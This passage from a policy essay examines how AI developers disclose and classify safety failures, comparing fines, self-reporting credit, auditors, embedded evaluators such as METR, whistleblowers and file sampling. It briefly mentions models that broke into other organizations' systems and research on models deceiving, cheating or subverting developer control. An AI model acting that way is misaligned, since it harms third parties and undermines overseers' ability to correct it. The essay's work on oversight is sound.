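If all three states imposed their maximum fine for a first violation, Larkfield would pay $3 million, which raises the expected cost of silence by only $400,000. Illinois alone would have to penalize about 35 separate violations for its fines to exceed $100 million. A state might argue that each false document or unreported incident was a separate violation, but it would first have to find each one. Most false safety claims now carry no fine, because these laws do not generally require developers to correct them.

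Fines of this size are negligible for the largest developers. California can penalize only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a company's annual revenue. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a 0.01 percent change in its share price from that level would change its market value by about $150 million.

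Small fines could still work where stigma is weak. Suppose customers don't care about a false claim, so that neither disclosure nor discovery would lose Larkfield any business. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, so disclosure is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Writing a notice and answering questions about it might well cost less. The state fines are therefore best suited to claims that investors and customers ignore, including many about harm to the public.

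Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum is $150 million, enough to reverse Larkfield's decision if the developer expected to pay all of it. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and European rules require developers to report a materially inaccurate risk assessment to the AI Office, not to the public.

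A legislator could apply the same percentage to a penalty for concealment. A large fine for the failure itself would discourage disclosure, because a developer that disclosed would be admitting to something that carries the fine. If Larkfield faced a $100 million penalty for the broken filter no matter how the news came out, disclosure would cost it $140 million, while staying silent would have an expected cost of $40.2 million.

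### Reduced penalties for prompt self-reporting

Forgiving that $100 million penalty for developers that report promptly would bring the cost of disclosure back to $40 million, just below the cost of silence. This works only because the penalty is large. Forgiving a $1 million fine would save Larkfield too little to affect its decision.

The SEC has offered this kind of credit since 2001, when it published 13 criteria for rewarding companies that report and correct their own wrongdoing, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana explains. Files (2011), in *SEC Enforcement*, tested whether companies actually received this credit after a restatement. Companies that disclosed sooner were less likely to be sanctioned, and they and their executives paid smaller penalties.

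But some kinds of candor increased the risk of SEC action. Companies that started their own independent investigation were more likely to face one, although they paid smaller penalties when they did. In the published version, Files suggested that their cooperation may have helped the SEC build its case. Announcing the restatement in a headline also made a sanction more likely, perhaps because SEC staff were more likely to see it. A manager who knew this might reasonably disclose the restatement in a footnote instead. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by promising in advance that a prominent notice will count in the developer's favor.

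A discount for prompt reporting can protect negligent developers. A developer might ignore an alert for months, then read it, report the failure within 72 hours and still get the discount. The discount should therefore depend on when the developer ought to have investigated. Larkfield left its alert unread for three days beyond the proposed five-business-day limit, so it should lose part of the discount. It should get no discount if the same filter fails again. The discount should also apply only to fines, so that it does not reduce compensation for people the failure injured.

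Regulators have to be careful about what they reward besides disclosure. *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation* (Files, Rasmussen and Martin, 2012) studied 1,162 enforcement actions and found that credit depended mostly on self-reporting and on remedies such as dismissing the employees responsible. If an AI regulator gave credit for dismissals, Larkfield could blame the engineer who read the 200 answers, and her colleagues would learn to ignore alerts. It would be safer to give credit for repairing the filter and the monitoring.

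Rivals might also learn from leniency that misreporting carries little penalty. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal found that companies began manipulating their earnings after others in their industry restated, unless an SEC action or a class-action lawsuit followed, according to *CFO*. In *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026) reproduced that result but found that it depended on how manipulation was measured. Using better measures, they found that rivals had been manipulating their earnings at the same time as the restating company, and reported less aggressively afterwards. This weakens the case against leniency, though it does not show that leniency is harmless.

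### Limits on using notices in lawsuits

Developers may fear lawsuits more than state fines. Adam Thierer told Bloomberg Government that an AI incident database could expose companies to litigation, and that a proposal with this effect would be hard to pass. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society argued instead that a company that takes part in safety reporting and acts on what it learns has evidence that it behaved reasonably. Her argument suits a careful developer but offers little to Larkfield, whose notice records that nobody read the alert.

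A law could bar people from using a correction notice as evidence that the developer was negligent. American law already has similar rules. Federal courts generally do not let an injured person prove negligence by showing that a company made repairs after an accident, partly because companies might otherwise leave the hazard in place. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars courts from receiving a company's mandatory report to the government as evidence, although the underlying records remain available.

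The same distinction answers much of the objection that such a limit protects careless companies. An injured customer could not quote Larkfield's notice, but could use it to work out what to ask for, and could still demand the company's logs, test results and emails and question the engineer. The protection should end if the notice is false, or if the dispute is about whether Larkfield warned people in time, since the notice is then the main evidence.

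This would still leave some injured people worse off. A large business can afford to reconstruct the fault from internal records, but an individual may not be able to, and a plain admission could have settled the case cheaply. The protection should therefore cover only notices published by the deadline. It is uncertain how much the protection would encourage disclosure. Honest accounting errors almost never led to fraud suits in Hennes and colleagues' sample, but an AI customer could sue for breach of contract or negligence without alleging fraud.

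### Separate labels for errors and misconduct

If customers can't tell an honest mistake from a cover-up, they may treat every notice with the same suspicion. A label distinguishing the two would let developers who made honest mistakes avoid some of that stigma.

The value of distinguishing errors from misconduct in disclosure notices depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose a 2 percent loss is fair for an error and 14 percent for misconduct, but readers treat every notice alike, so each company suffers the average loss. If 3 percent of notices involve misconduct, the average is 2.4 percent, and an honest company loses only slightly more than it should. If 29 percent do, the average is 5.5 percent, and an honest company loses nearly three times what it should. No comparable figures exist for AI failures, so a regulator can't yet tell which case is closer to the situation in AI.

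The weakness is that a developer would choose the milder label. Negligence makes this worse because it falls between the two labels. Larkfield did not switch off its filter on purpose, but it went ten days without reading an alert, and calling that an "honest error" would be generous. A company that did not intend to deceive could use the "honest error" label to suggest that it had done nothing wrong.

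The first notice should therefore give only the facts, including whether anyone altered records, and leave out the label. After investigating, a regulator could label the failure an error despite reasonable checks, negligence or deliberate misconduct. Hennes and colleagues had to sort restatements into errors and deliberate misreporting largely from what companies disclosed, including signs that a board suspected intent. Share prices moved very differently in the two groups, so investors could evidently tell many of the cases apart without an official label.

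### Whether AI developers have suffered for disclosing

There is no good estimate of how much disclosure has cost AI developers. OpenAI was privately held throughout 2026, and Anthropic was until November 19 of that year, so neither had a public share price when it disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Google and Meta have long been listed, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so they could lose many customers over a model's fault without a visible change in their share price.

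The available cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic's summer disclosures did not prevent its listing, though nobody knows what the company would have been worth without them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced demands from legislators and an investigation by California's attorney general. Both the attack and its disclosure contributed to this response, and silence might have made it worse. It is just as hard to tell how much of Cruise's losses came from the crash and how much from the incomplete report.

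The clearest share price reaction came after outsiders found an error. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after reporters noticed that an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot contained a false statement about a space telescope. The decline also followed Microsoft's launch of a competing search product, so investors may have been reacting more to the competition than to the mistake.

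One company's failures may also damage the reputations of others. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. If he is right, some developers' reputations are already suffering from failures that others never disclosed.

Anthropic's listing makes better research possible, but collecting enough data will take time. If its shares normally move about 3 percent a day relative to the market, a 2 percent fall after one notice would look no different from ordinary trading. Researchers would need about 35 such notices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average fall of that size over two days. Developers' records of canceled contracts would provide evidence sooner, and a regulator could ask for them in confidence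 after each major correction.

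## Who checks the company's classification

A developer that wrongly calls a failure minor avoids the public notice and any fine attached to it, so someone else has to review the failures that the developer calls minor. This reviewer needs access to those cases, income that does not depend on the developer, and freedom to publish a disagreement. Each of the usual reviewers in accounting lacks at least one of these.

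### Auditors, directors and the SEC

The outside auditor is in the best position to see small accounting errors. It lists the misstatements it finds, and management can leave one uncorrected, or "waive" it, if the auditor agrees that it is immaterial. But the company pays the auditor and can replace it. Since 2002, a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, has had to hire and oversee the auditor. The committee's members are still company directors, who often lose their seats after a restatement.

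An auditor also has its own reason to be lenient about errors in past years, because a reissuance shows the public that the auditor approved incorrect accounts. Acito and colleagues found that auditors appeared to tolerate larger errors in past years than in the current one, which fits this motive. But that evidence is indirect, and it excludes every error that an auditor let managers leave uncorrected.

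The SEC doesn't depend on the company's money, but its staff normally see only what the company has disclosed. When they write to question a correction, the company has ten days to explain its reasoning. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they write again. The letters become public once the exchange is over.

SEC staff challenged 17 of the 108 explanations that Acito and colleagues studied, or about 16 percent. In ten cases they asked for a fuller analysis, and in seven they disagreed that the error was immaterial. They disputed the size of the error in 6.4 percent of cases, although most of the errors exceeded 5 percent of earnings in at least one period.

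Even open disagreement rarely changed the outcome. The SEC eventually accepted four of the seven disputed judgments and did not reply to a fifth company's defense. It asked the other two companies to file non-reliance notices, and one complied. The other, which had misclassified an amount equal to 93 percent of its cash balance, refused to file the notice or to label its accounts "restated," and the SEC took no further action.

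SEC staff were more likely to challenge a company that admitted one of Bulletin 99's considerations applied, but the size of the error made no significant difference. The evidence is weak because there were only 17 challenges, but it suggests that a company could avoid a challenge by admitting less. Acito and colleagues thought the SEC's deference was defensible because these judgments are subjective and the study found little sign of manipulation. The prospect of a public letter may also deter some bad classifications.

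### Restatements after a change of auditor

New auditors may find errors that their predecessors missed or waived. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, reported in *Data Points* (2025) that from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29 percent of companies with reissuances had changed auditor in the year before the announcement. Among companies generally, 11 percent changed auditor each year.

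About 3 percent of companies announced a reissuance each year. These averages imply that roughly 8 percent of companies that changed auditor announced one within a year, compared with 2.4 percent of those that did not.

The figures do not show that changing auditors helps uncover errors. Companies in financial trouble may be more likely both to lose their auditor and to have errors in their accounts. A company may also find an error, replace its auditor because of it, and announce the restatement months later. The PCAOB published averages and did not test these explanations.

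A company can also silence a reviewer by replacing it. To limit this, American rules require a listed company that changes auditors to disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor over its accounts. The company must also file a letter in which that auditor states whether it agrees with the company's version. An AI developer that ends an assessor's access does not have to do either.

### Illinois's annual audits

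From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor will examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and has adequate internal controls. The audit report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

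Because the act includes incident reporting, a thorough auditor should look at events the developer decided not to report. The auditor would have less reason to look at a false safety claim that the developer quietly corrected, since the act does not generally require corrections. If legislators added a duty to correct such claims, the annual audit would cover it, and no new institution would be needed.

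The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, so the auditor has the same conflict of interest as an accounting firm. The developer also controls the first public version of the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that misses the audit can face the same fines as one that fails to report an incident.

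### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic has encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

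Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. It said it withholds the architectural details because METR also works with other developers and could leak them by accident. Withholding customer data matters more for classification. In the Larkfield example, the engineer discovered the fault by reading 200 of the model's answers to users. A reviewer who could not read such answers would struggle to tell whether a failure in a public product was minor.

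METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic also decides what belongs in those categories. METR may publicly describe the access it received.

METR has already used its freedom to disagree. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold." This is close to an auditor disputing a company's claim that an error is immaterial. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report, and published both versions of its own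 review so that readers could compare them.

For a review published on October 20, METR read a private version of another part of the August report. According to 春夏冬, the examples in it persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. Anthropic had commissioned the review under older terms and had the right to block it, but removed nothing.

Anthropic allowed less disclosure a few weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Readers therefore know how much they are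 taking on trust, but they can't check the conclusion.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay METR for that assessment but gave it free use of its models. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic midway dropped a planned METR check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

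Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. METR is small, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argued that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's published disagreements show that it is not a captive reviewer, but not what would happen if it called a failure major when Anthropic had a great deal to lose.

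### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would work inside the company, each with a limited subject. They are METR; Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how AI models misbehave; and Goodfire, which analyzes what happens inside the models.

Transluce's work comes closest to checking published safety claims. It will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

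- OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but covers its computing costs and approves the staff it sends.
- Transluce can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can state whether they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
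- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

The restriction on internal models would matter if a developer blamed a failure on a prototype. Transluce could tell the board's committee that the public model had the same flaw, but the public would learn only what Transluce found in the public model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract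 work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access." Transluce said its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

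Internal messages would be particularly useful for checking classifications. A file might contain a tidy explanation for classifying a failure as minor, even though the engineers had argued in their messages for a public warning.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a more basic objection to AI auditing. Developers do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might resist human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims, which an assessor would try to confirm or disprove, but this would not settle how to measure the hardest risks. A reviewer of minor corrections has an easier task, because it can compare the developer's explanation with the test results and logs without deciding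 whether the model is safe overall.

### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

An employee may know that managers classified a serious failure as minor, even if no outside assessor has seen the file. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Illinois also bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

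Larkfield's engineer could probably use the California protection, because her evidence concerned biological weapons. An engineer who discovered that a stated refusal rate for hacking requests was false would have a weaker case, since the law does not require the developer to correct it. If the law did require corrections, a deliberate misclassification would be a violation that employees could report. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so an employee who went to a newspaper could not rely on it.

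Outside researchers can publish whatever they find, and many take no money from developers. An outside group connected OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems incident. But outside researchers cannot see the developer's list of minor failures, and their results may be hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that reproducing a test can require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent.

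| Reviewer | Can it see minor failures? | Is it free of the developer's money? | Can it publish a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Probably, if they bear on compliance | No | Through the developer's redacted copy |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, unless they require customer data | Mostly | Yes, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Only within its subject | Mostly | Yes, except about internal models |
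| Employee | Those known to colleagues | No | Not under SB 53's protection |
| Outside researcher | Only what the public model reveals | Often | Yes |

METR comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but only because Anthropic chose to let it in.

### Sampling the minor decisions

A reviewer doesn't need to read every file to detect misclassified failures. Suppose a developer calls 2,000 failures minor in a year, and 100 of them, or 5 percent, should have been major. If a reviewer picks ten files at random, the chance that all ten were classified correctly is 60 percent. With 58 files, the chance of finding no mistakes falls below 5 percent.

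| Failures wrongly called minor | Share of the 2,000 | Files needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 5% | 58 |
| 40 | 2% | 143 |
| 20 | 1% | 277 |

At four hours a file, one person could review 58 files in about six weeks. The number of files needed hardly depends on the size of the developer. With 20,000 minor failures and the same 5 percent error rate, the reviewer would need to check 59 files.

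These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every mistake. A reviewer who missed half of them would need about twice as many files. People can honestly disagree about some classifications, so the reviewer should count one as wrong only if the developer's recorded reasons could not reasonably support it.

A sample this small can reveal a problem but can't measure it precisely. If 3 of the 58 files were misclassified, the true error rate could be from about 1 to 14 percent, or roughly 20 to nearly 300 of the 2,000 failures. The developer should then have to recheck all 2,000 at its own expense.

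Random sampling is also likely to miss a single disastrous mistake, because any particular file has a 2.9 percent chance of being among the 58. The reviewer should therefore also read every file that involves weapons, falls just short of the major class or records an objection from the developer's own staff.

The SEC queried 4 percent of quiet corrections. Reviewing the same share of the 2,000 files would mean reading 80, more than enough to detect a 5 percent error rate if the reviewer chose them at random. The SEC's experience suggests that getting a company to issue a notice is harder than asking for one, since a company could refuse the request and face no further action. An AI regulator would need the power to order a correction notice when a review finds that a failure was major.

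The regulator should draw the sample of failures itself, from a complete numbered list that the developer has already submitted. It should separately sample the internal log, because a developer can also avoid scrutiny by recording a minor failure as trivial. It should also sample alerts that the developer dismissed, because failures that never reached the list would otherwise escape review.

Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report urged California to strengthen its system for assessing AI developers. Money is one obstacle. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, but said in its October announcement that a pooled fund or the government should eventually cover such costs. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support by December 15, 2026. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers for administering the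 state's AI act. A similar fee could pay reviewers the state selects, so that no developer could threaten to take its business elsewhere.

The reviewer should also be able to publish the number of wrong classifications it found, such as 3 in 58 files, without the developer's approval. The number reveals no trade secrets, and customers could use it to judge how far to trust the developer's other decisions.
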